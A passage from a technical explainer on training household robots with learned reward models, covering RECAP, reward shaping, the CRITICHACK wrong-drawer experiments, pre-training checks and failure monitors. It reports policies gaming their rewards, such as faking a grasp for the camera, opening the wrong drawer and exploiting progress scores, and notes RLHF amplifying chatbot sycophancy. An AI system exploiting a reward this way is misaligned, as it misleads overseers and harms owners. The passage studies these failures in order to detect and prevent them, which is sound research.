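$V$ is the value function's prediction, $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take 1,000 more steps, before rescaling, and one second later predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot has saved 50 steps. If the robot instead grips the wrong edge and the prediction rises to 1,300, the advantage is −350.

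RECAP keeps the bad movements and labels them. During training, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to imitate both kinds of movement, each under its own label. Once the robot is deployed, its input always contains the positive label, so it produces movements like those labelled positive in training. The deployed robot no longer runs the value function.

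The threshold controls the optimization pressure. The company usually set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's latest attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the policy already folded reliably but slowly, it allowed only about 10%. Developers can add more pressure after training, by sharpening the policy's preference for positive movements:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}$$

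Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy makes movement $a$ in situation $o$. Suppose the robot has only two possible movements, and one has a probability of 10% without a label and 30% with the positive label. The robot chooses that movement 30% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 62% of the time with $\beta = 2$. Amin and colleagues found that high values of $\beta$ could make the motions too aggressive, so they used moderate ones, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where sharpening helped.

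In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot gets into trouble. RECAP labels every movement in a saved correction positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. If an operator moves the wine glass out of the way, the policy will learn this as a good movement even though it delays the fold. Clumsy corrections also get the positive label. The team acknowledges that operators aren't always optimal and that taking over can disrupt the task, and uses corrections mainly for large mistakes. Two rounds of T-shirt training, with 300 attempts each, used no corrections.

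Without a correction, RECAP can discourage careful behaviour. Suppose the robot spends one second moving the glass aside, and the predicted time to finish the shirt stays at 1,000 steps. The advantage is −50, so the action would almost certainly get a negative label if only the top 10% count as positive. Knocking the glass over while folding doesn't lower the advantage unless the value function has learned that such accidents tend to end in a failure label. Whether it learns this depends on what people count as failure. For espresso, spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter counted, whereas the criteria for laundry covered the fold, its placement and the time taken.

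Changing what counts as success can change the robot's behaviour. In one experiment, a fold succeeded only if the T-shirt's collar was centred and facing up. The shirt started in a position from which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time, without new demonstrations or corrections. This is encouraging for oversight, but the result covers only one shirt in one starting position, and a person first had to identify the collar's position as a requirement.

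On the harder tasks, RECAP also more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) say in the conference version of the paper that they tested each policy in the same setting where it had practised. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a home it has never entered.

Using a score more directly does not necessarily produce a better robot. In tests with T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same data. One weighted the examples by advantage, much as RA-BC weights them by progress. Its policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. The other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It was stable only when the team kept the policy very close to its starting point, and under that constraint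 it improved little.

### What followed RECAP in 2026

Other groups soon built on the method. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) conditions the policy on a predicted value, which estimates how good the outcome will be, and on the output of a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change. The policy therefore depends on two predictions, either of which could be wrong.

*RePO-VLA* (2026) addresses a gap in the experience that RECAP learns from. A competent policy's own attempts contain few examples of severe trouble, so the researchers deliberately caused slips and moved objects out of place, then recorded people correcting them. The paper also compares its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's advantage conditioning and concludes that the two are complementary. Staged accidents seem especially useful for a household robot, since the worst accidents should be rare in ordinary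 practice.

Physical Intelligence moved from specialists to a single general policy. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that this policy matches the success rates of the RECAP specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes, and is sometimes faster. The policy learned partly from recordings made during RECAP training, labelled for speed and quality. If a specialist picked up a habit from a faulty value function, the general policy could learn it from those recordings. Investigators would therefore also have to ask which rewards shaped the policies that produced the training data. They may soon have more stages of training to trace, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models for their own robots.

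### Reinforcement learning against the score

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and repeats, so people can inspect the result between rounds. Online reinforcement learning updates the policy while the robot practises, and the policy can drift towards movements that nobody demonstrated. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small network, updated hundreds of times per second, learns to edit the movements of a larger policy. After 15 minutes of robot data, the robot plugged in an Ethernet cable in a median of 66 time steps, compared with 146 for human operators and 228 for the original policy. Training penalized edits that strayed far from the original movement, which limits this drift.

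A robot can learn several tasks at once just as quickly. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that one policy for five tasks reached about 90% success after two hours of practice, with fewer human interventions than a method that learned only from corrections. A robot may also learn a bad habit in two hours if the reward is wrong.

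A reward that arrives only at the end of a long chore gives little guidance, so developers often want to reward the robot for progress along the way. Liang and colleagues offer Robometer for this, as well as for filtering data and detecting failures, although these uses put very different amounts of optimisation pressure on the same network. The two obvious ways to turn its score into a reward have quite different effects.

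#### Paying for changes in progress

One danger is that a robot could earn the same reward repeatedly by folding a sleeve, unfolding it and folding it again. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The developer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that rates every state $s$ of the world, and adds this payment to the task's own reward whenever the state changes from $s$ to $s'$:

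$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A progress score can serve as the potential. With $\gamma = 1$, the payments over an attempt of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because everything in between cancels. If folding a sleeve raises the score from 0.4 to 0.6, the robot earns 0.2. Unfolding it costs 0.2 and refolding it earns 0.2 again, so the total is the same as for folding it once.

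Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such payments do not change which policies are best under the original task reward. For attempts that end, the potential of the final state has to be fixed, normally at zero, so that the total payment doesn't depend on what the robot did. Shaping cannot correct omissions in the task reward, such as leaving out the wine glass. If a developer uses changes in progress as the only reward, the theorem doesn't help, because there is no separate task reward to preserve, and the robot earns the final score minus the initial one.

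The cancellation also requires the score to fall when the work comes undone. Suppose the sleeve comes loose and the score stays at 0.6. The robot keeps a reward of 0.2 for a fold that no longer exists, and if refolding raises the score to 0.8, it gets another 0.2 for the same sleeve. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the same state always has the same potential, but a model that scores a whole video can give the same shirt different scores depending on what came before. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, no evaluator tracked such losses reliably. The remedy also fails if a developer rewards increases in the score without penalizing decreases. The robot then gets 0.2 each time it unfolds and refolds the sleeve, even if the score is perfectly accurate.

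#### Paying for the level of progress

The alternative is to give the robot its current score as a reward at every step. If the attempt ends when the shirt is finished, the robot can get more reward by delaying. A robot with a score of 0.9 that finishes on the next step receives 1.0 and nothing more, whereas one that waits for 100 steps receives 90 and can still finish afterwards.

Letting the attempt continue after the shirt is finished removes this incentive, but rewarding the robot at each step for its current score still discourages repairs. Suppose a crooked fold scores 0.9, and fixing it means spending 100 steps at 0.5 before reaching 1.0. The robot loses 0.4 × 100 = 40 in reward during the repair and then gains an extra 0.1 per step, so it needs another 400 steps to break even. If the developer rewards changes in the score instead, the robot loses 0.4 when the score drops and gains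 0.5 when it rises, for a net gain of 0.1 as soon as the repair is done.

### Why more pressure needs a more accurate score

Developers often limit reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the one that imitation produced. Amin and colleagues give the known solution for a common form of this penalty, here with $\lambda$ for its strength:

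$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(o,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the penalty and so increases the optimization pressure. Suppose an error in the score makes the advantage of a careless movement 0.5 too high. The error multiplies the odds of that movement by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, when $\lambda = 1$, and by $e^{5}$, or about 148, when $\lambda = 0.1$. To keep the distortion below a factor of two, the error has to be smaller than about $0.7\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is ten times smaller, the largest acceptable error is too.

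This calculation treats the error as fixed, which is probably optimistic, because a policy in training also finds new situations in which the score is wrong. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a frozen reward model raised both task success and wrong-object failures. They conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the more strongly a policy is optimized against it. To choose among attempts, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, but rewarding a policy for progress requires a score that falls when progress is lost, reflects whether the instruction's constraints were met, and indicates when the cameras can't see enough. None of the 27 evaluators they tested met all of these requirements. They recommend testing a reward model in the role it will have, first in selecting attempts and rejecting known bad behaviour, then in controlled policy updates,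 and finally in full reinforcement learning.

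## How training against the score rewards the wrong outcome

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, with people judging its attempts from video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to hold its hand in front of an object without gripping it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. People picked the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long, a network learned a reward that would explain their choices, and the policy trained against that network. Because people preferred clips that looked like a grasp, the training favoured movements that looked like one, whether or not the robot gripped the object.

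OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge. This fixed one illusion in one scene, and someone had to notice the illusion first.

Christiano and colleagues also found that the reward model needs fresh judgments as the policy changes. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to almost endless rallies. A developer who trains a robot against a frozen reward model takes the same risk.

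Anyone watching an endless rally can tell that something has gone wrong, but a fault is harder to notice when the robot is also getting better at its task.

### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. An unsuccessful attempt was a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. All remaining attempts were "other failures", and most of them achieved little. The simulator recorded the drawers' true positions, but the reward models did not receive them.

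The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The team then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 practice attempts per run, and varied only the reward. One reward was Robometer's estimate of whether the task was complete, and another was RoboReward's grade. A third was the setup that Robometer's developers published for reinforcement learning, which combines Robometer's progress score with a penalty for every step and stops the attempt once the success estimate exceeds 0.6. As a control, the team trained some copies on true completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

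| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward's grade | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each row averages three or five training runs, and the team tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. It later added three runs each for Robometer's success estimate and true completion. Wrong-object failures increased more in all eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight control runs. The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward must be the cause of the difference.

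Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but in about half of the additional successes the robot also opened the upper drawer. With true completion, success rose by 14.5 points, and 10.8 of those points came from successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone.

In a second layout, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. The training mostly taught an ineffective robot to open a drawer, often the wrong one. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in ways other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Hardly any of the increase in wrong-object failures came from attempts that used to succeed, since 45 successes became wrong-object failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

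The team then ran the policies on a real Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one and 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rewards runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that training with Robometer led to more of these failures, but not how many more. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. After training with Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer (29 trials) more often than it succeeded (21).

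Opening the wrong drawer does no harm. But a household robot that learned to throw away cartons this way could get better at throwing out the sour milk and also throw out the box of pills more often.

### Why the usual checks passed

Before training against a reward model, a developer would normally check that it distinguishes successes from failures. The standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good.

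Between successes and wrong-object failures, however, it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because wrong-object failures made up just 72 of the 424 failures. For the other 352, the AUROC was 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

A test set full of attempts in which the robot achieves little can make almost any reward model look accurate. In the second layout, Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 for separating successes from wrong-object failures, so it usually scored the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

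The other usual check is whether the success rate rises during training, and it did.

To test how the instruction affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and attempts that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. The mismatched instructions that Liang and colleagues used in its training seem to have taught it only the first distinction. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

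### How training changes the mix of outcomes

It may seem odd that wrong-object failures increase even when the reward model scores successes slightly higher. The explanation follows from the penalty, described earlier, for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose that there are only a few kinds of outcome. Outcome $c$ has a starting share $p_c$ and a score $r_c$, and training can choose new shares $q_c$. It maximizes

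$$\sum_c q_c r_c \;-\; \lambda \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the new shares have moved from the old ones, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Now move a tiny share from outcome $a$ to outcome $b$. Per unit moved, the average score changes by $r_b - r_a$, and the penalty changes by $\lambda\log(q_b/p_b) - \lambda\log(q_a/p_a)$. At the best mix no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal. This means that $r_c - \lambda\log(q_c/p_c)$ has the same value for every outcome. Solving for $q_c$ gives

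$$q_c = \frac{p_c\,e^{r_c/\lambda}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{r_k/\lambda}}$$

The formula multiplies each starting share by $e^{r_c/\lambda}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength of this reweighting, or tilt, is $1/\lambda$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They point out that without a penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring behaviour.

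Here is the calculation for the drawer task with a tilt of strength 1. The score of 0.18 for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Starting share | Average score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share × $e^{\text{score}}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58% |

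The fifth column adds up to about 1.41, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the new shares. An outcome becomes more common if its multiplier is greater than 1.41. With a weak tilt, this means its score is above the average of all attempts. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, above the average of 0.32, so their share grows at the expense of the other failures, even though successes score slightly higher.

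In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false beliefs. With weak optimization, chatbots agree more often if the reward model scores agreeing higher, on average, than correcting the user.

The table simplifies by treating every attempt in a class as having the same score. Luo and colleagues reweighted each of the 512 attempts by its own score, and set the strength of the reweighting so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, but training also produces new behaviour, so the rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

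In the simplified model, wrong-object failures become more common until the average score of all attempts reaches 0.61, at a tilt of about 9. They then make up 37% of attempts, and successes slowly replace them as the tilt increases further. Real scores vary within each type of outcome, and under strong pressure the type with the very highest scores becomes the most common. In a separate experiment, the team left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which chose among 24 fixed patterns of the random noise that the policy turns into movements. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. In another, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 of 64, and successes fell from 10 to 4. A developer would notice such a collapse, but the problem is harder to notice with milder training because the success rate still rises.

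The rule also suggests that training is most likely to make wrong-object failures more common while a robot is still bad at a chore. Suppose the scores stay the same, but the starting policy succeeds 95% of the time, with 1% wrong-object failures and 4% other failures. The average score is then about 0.62, so wrong-object failures, which score 0.61, would become slightly rarer. This suggests a lower risk for well-practised folding, but not for a new request in an unfamiliar kitchen.

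### A prediction about stacked cubes

Luo and colleagues used a second simulated task to test whether their explanation also predicts when the problem will not occur. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a second cube, the decoy, where it was. The decoy was either blue or almost the same red as the first cube. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube took the place of stacking the right one. The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong stacks and right stacks, not between wrong stacks and the average of all attempts.

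Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The team therefore predicted that training with the near-red decoy would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy was in the second position. As predicted, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero when the cubes changed places. In a third arrangement, the decoy was again in the second position, but training alternated between near-red and blue decoys. Robometer scored blue stacks so low that, across both colours, stacks from the target's position scored higher overall. The team therefore predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

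The rule is easy to misapply. When the target was in the second position, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 on average, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. A developer who used the comparison from the drawer task would have predicted more wrong stacks, but they disappeared.

### Checking a reward before training

The explanation needs only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues turned it into a check that a developer can do before any training:

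1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with. For the drawer, those are all attempts. For the cubes, they are the correct stacks.

This check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The labels can come from a simulator or a person watching the videos. On the real arm's 120 trials with the starting policy, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

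The check was right in all nine studies the team ran. In the five where it flagged the reward, training on the reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome did. In the other four, it produced no more. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training and two afterwards.

This record is good but narrow. The nine studies cover two simulated tasks, and the real-world trials cover one of those tasks, on one arm in a laboratory. Nobody has tried the check in a home. Its users must also know in advance which mistake to label, and the starting policy must make that mistake often enough to measure. If a robot throws away the pills once in a thousand attempts, there is a 60% chance that 512 attempts will contain no example. Developers could get more examples by staging the mistake, such as by steering the robot by hand, but staged mistakes may not look like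 the policy's own.

A reward that fails the check has to be changed, because training more gently does not solve the problem. In the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were already rising after a quarter of the training and were higher at every later test. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't work either, because the difference ranks wrong-object failures above successes.

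### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues propose to stop the robot from earning reward by moving objects that the instruction does not name. After each attempt, a program loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It returns the unnamed objects to their starting positions, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the named middle drawer, the new frames show the upper drawer as it was at the start and the middle drawer still not open, so the score is low.

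With these re-rendered pictures, the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The reward therefore passed the check, and training with it raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

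As a control, the team re-rendered the pictures without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

The team tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than that, because pulling on a cabinet shakes it. These attempts lost their reward, and after training the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts. In a home, too, a robot can hardly take a plate from a crowded counter without nudging something.

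Re-rendering requires a simulator because the program needs a record of where every object was, so that it can move some of them back and produce the picture the camera would have taken. A video from a real kitchen contains no such record. Developers can still train a policy in simulation and then use it on a real robot, as the team did, but the simulator must include the kinds of objects the robot might confuse. Someone must also decide which objects the instruction refers to. That is easy for "open the middle drawer" and much harder for "clear the counter", which doesn't mention the plates or the letter.

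The repair also removes the reward for moving the wrong object, but it doesn't add a penalty for doing so. If the robot knocks over a wine glass while opening the right drawer, the new pictures show the glass standing where it was, so the attempt scores as well as a careful one.

Another option is to train a small network, called a verifier, on attempts with known outcomes. For the second drawer layout, the team trained one on 384 labelled attempts. Training against the verifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and multiplying its output by Robometer's score did not help further. But a verifier covers only one task, whereas a general reward model is appealing because it can score any chore.

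### Comparing perceived and true success

A more general way to find exploitation is to plot a policy's success as scored by the reward model against its actual success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SOLE-R1* for 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Their reward model, SOLE-R1, writes a short explanation of what has changed since the previous time step, then gives a progress score. Each policy started with random movements and learned only from the predicted scores, which put about as much optimization pressure on the reward model as possible.

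Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. Policies trained with the general-purpose models often had high predicted progress but almost no true success, which means they had learned to exploit the score. When SOLE-R1 failed, its scores usually stayed low, so the policy had too little guidance to learn from. This is a much better way for a household robot's training to fail, because the developer can see from the score that it hasn't worked.

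The team also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the errors by main cause. The reward model wrongly detected success in 9% of cases for SOLE-R1, 42% for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as a first contact or a button press.

Its resistance to exploitation seems to depend on training with realistic failures. The full version's training data included simulated attempts that went wrong when random movements were inserted. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version only on expert videos and reversed copies of them, policies exploited it considerably more. For example, a gripper could get credit for progress by hovering near a handle without pulling anything. This is further evidence that reversed video is a poor substitute for real mistakes.

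The comparison doesn't count wrong-object failures separately, and many of the instructions, such as "Open the drawer", don't require the robot to choose between similar objects. In a separate test on recorded attempts, SOLE-R1 did distinguish correct from incorrect grasps and placements. But scoring recorded attempts doesn't test what happens when a policy is trained to maximize the reward, and the team warns that policies can still exploit errors in the reward when conditions change. A plot of this kind also requires the true outcome, which is available in a simulator but not in a home.

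### Withholding reward when the match is poor

*RARM*, short for Reference-Anchored Reward Model, takes a different approach and gives no reward when the model is unsure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, start with one successful demonstration of the task and cut it into short overlapping clips. Each clip $j$ has a progress value $k_j$ between 0 and 1, based on its position in the demonstration. During training, a network compares the robot's most recent movements with all the clips and finds the best match, $j^*$, with similarity $g$. The progress estimate is then

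$$p_t = \begin{cases} k_{j^*} & \text{if } g \ge \delta_{j^*} \text{ and } k_{j^*} > p_{t-1} \\ p_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta_{j^*}$ is the confidence gate, which a program sets in advance for each clip by comparing the demonstration with itself. The robot receives a reward of 1 whenever $p_t$ rises and 0 otherwise. If a shirt ends up in a shape that resembles nothing in the demonstration, the match is poor and the robot gets no reward. It also gets no reward for folding and unfolding the same sleeve, because the estimate has to exceed its previous maximum.

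Yang and colleagues compare one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the gate, and almost 1.9 times as much without it. With Robometer, under the same rule of rewarding only new maxima, it received 0.88 times as much. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence, but results on a real two-armed robot are consistent with it. After 90 practice attempts, the robot folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 trials with RARM, 9 with Robometer and 7 with a plain signal for success or failure. When the task was to hand an object from one arm to the other, Robometer did worse than the plain signal, with 5 successes against 14, so a misleading progress reward can be worse than no progress reward.

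The gate has a drawback, which is that the estimate never falls. A robot that drops a half-folded shirt keeps the reward it has earned, although it can't earn that reward again. The gate also tests only whether the robot's movements look like the demonstration. Opening the upper drawer may look enough like opening the middle one to pass this test, and RARM is given no instruction that specifies which drawer the owner meant. Yang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and they list other weaknesses, including large changes of viewpoint or scene, small differences in grip or contact, and repetitive tasks, which would include folding a basket of shirts.

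## Detecting failures when the score keeps rising

When a robot drops a half-folded shirt, its score should fall. If the score stays high during training, the policy keeps the reward for folding that has been undone. When the robot is working in a home, the same error means nobody learns of the drop until the owner returns. Failure detection therefore needs to withdraw the reward during training, and stop the robot or call a person in the home.

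### What each job requires

During training, a developer can score the complete video of an attempt after it ends. Random errors in these scores do limited harm because they partly cancel over the many attempts the policy learns from. A monitor in a home has only the frames up to the present, and it may have less than a second between the arm touching a wine glass and the glass tipping over. Each false alarm also interrupts somebody. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, a monitor has to request help early enough to avoid the failure but selectively enough to limit human effort.

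Training and monitoring also need different kinds of score. A reward should fall as soon as the shirt slips out of the gripper, but a monitor need not call the owner if the robot will pick the shirt up three seconds later. Liang and colleagues' survey notes that a value function, which predicts the eventual outcome, can stay high after a setback if recovery is likely. That makes it a poor measure of the shirt's present state but a reasonable basis for deciding whether to call someone. A progress score might fall equally far when the robot drops a shirt and when it drops a glass, even though the robot can recover only from dropping the shirt.

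### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues released a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K with their survey. It has 1,117 videos of real robots performing 52 tasks, with five types of robot and up to three cameras. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are actual policy failures rather than reversed or relabelled successes. The videos cover fewer than 220 separate attempts, because many show the same attempt from another camera or pair it with a narrower instruction.

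For each task, the team wrote down which conditions earn credit and when the robot loses it. Annotators marked every completion, failed attempt and loss of credit in the videos, and a program turned the marks into a reference score that can fall as well as rise. The annotators also recorded whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task.

The benchmark includes four kinds of contrast, each of which separates real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

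- **Motion without effect.** The robot moves a watering can over a plant, but no water comes out.
- **Broken constraint.** The robot grasps, carries and releases a product without a fault, but into the wrong basket.
- **Achievement later lost.** The robot puts books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf off the table.
- **Decisive view hidden.** The camera on the robot's wrist does not show where the object ended up.

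For the hidden views, the right response is to report that the evidence is insufficient. The team tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialized reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model that chooses among fixed answers.

### Why agreement with frame order misleads

Developers commonly judge progress scores by value-order correlation (VOC), which TOPReward used. VOC measures how well the scores correlate with the order of the frames in successful videos, and a perfect VOC is 1.

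Suppose a robot drops a shirt once but still finishes the fold, and the true progress at six moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. From lowest to highest, these values have ranks 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 and 6, whereas the frames have ranks 1 to 6. With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks at each moment and $n$ for the number of moments, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.83$$

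A reward model that gave the true progress at every moment would get 0.83, while one that missed the drop completely could get 1. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and instead compares scores with labels that fall during mistakes.

Liang and colleagues use a version of VOC based on the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and it has the same flaw. As a control, they included a clock that ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, although it can never detect a setback. Among the specialized models, RoboReward had one of the highest VOCs (0.807) but was the worst at detecting setbacks. In 131 attempts, progress fell at some point or the robot did not finish. Robometer's scores followed the clock more closely than the true state of the task in 75% of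 these attempts, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Plain accuracy is no better a measure. The main test checks whether the score moved in the same direction as the true state in every one-second step in which the true state changed. Of the 17,381 steps, 1,702 were falls. A program that always answered "rising" would be right 90.2% of the time, more often than any of the evaluators.

### What the alarm rates would mean for an owner

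Two numbers determine how useful an alarm is. Recall, $R$, is the share of setbacks that the evaluator detects, and precision, $P$, is the share of its alarms that are real. For every 100 setbacks, it detects $100R$ and raises $100R/P$ alarms, so the number of false alarms is

$$100R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right)$$

GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the general-purpose models at detecting setbacks, had a recall of 0.355 and a precision of 0.326 when it compared pairs of frames one second apart. At those rates, it would detect about 36 of every 100 setbacks and raise about 73 false alarms. When it scored the whole sequence of frames at once, its recall was 0.244 and its precision was 0.736, so it would detect about 24 of every 100 setbacks and raise about 9 false alarms.

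The table shows the same calculation for some specialized models. VLAC-Cut, whose training included recordings of failures and recoveries, had the best balance of recall and precision among the single-camera models. RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete.

| Evaluator | Setbacks detected, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of frames | 36 | 73 |
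| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 24 | 9 |
| VLAC-Cut | 27 | 70 |
| Robometer | 26 | 119 |
| RynnValue (4 billion parameters) | 51 | 281 |
| RoboReward | 4 | 17 |

Suppose a robot has ten setbacks in a day. With the pairs method, the owner would get about eleven messages, seven of them false, and would not hear about six of the setbacks. Most people would probably mute the alarm within a week. With the whole-sequence method, the owner would get about three messages, usually with at most one false, and could take each one seriously. But seven or eight setbacks would go unreported, so the owner could infer little about the robot's behavior from a day without messages.

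A company with remote operators might prefer the pairs method, since an operator can dismiss a false alarm by glancing at the video. For 50 such robots, operators would check about 545 alarms a day to find 180 of the 500 setbacks.

These rates don't transfer directly to a home. In the whole-sequence test, GPT-6.1 Sol received the complete video in one request, so it could use frames from after a drop to score the moment of the drop. A live monitor has no later frames, so the test is better evidence about scoring recordings for training than about raising alarms. The pairs method doesn't need later frames, but the count leaves out seconds in which nothing changed. Those seconds would add false alarms, because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. On the other hand, a setback that lasts several seconds counts several times in the table and gives a monitor several chances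 to detect it.

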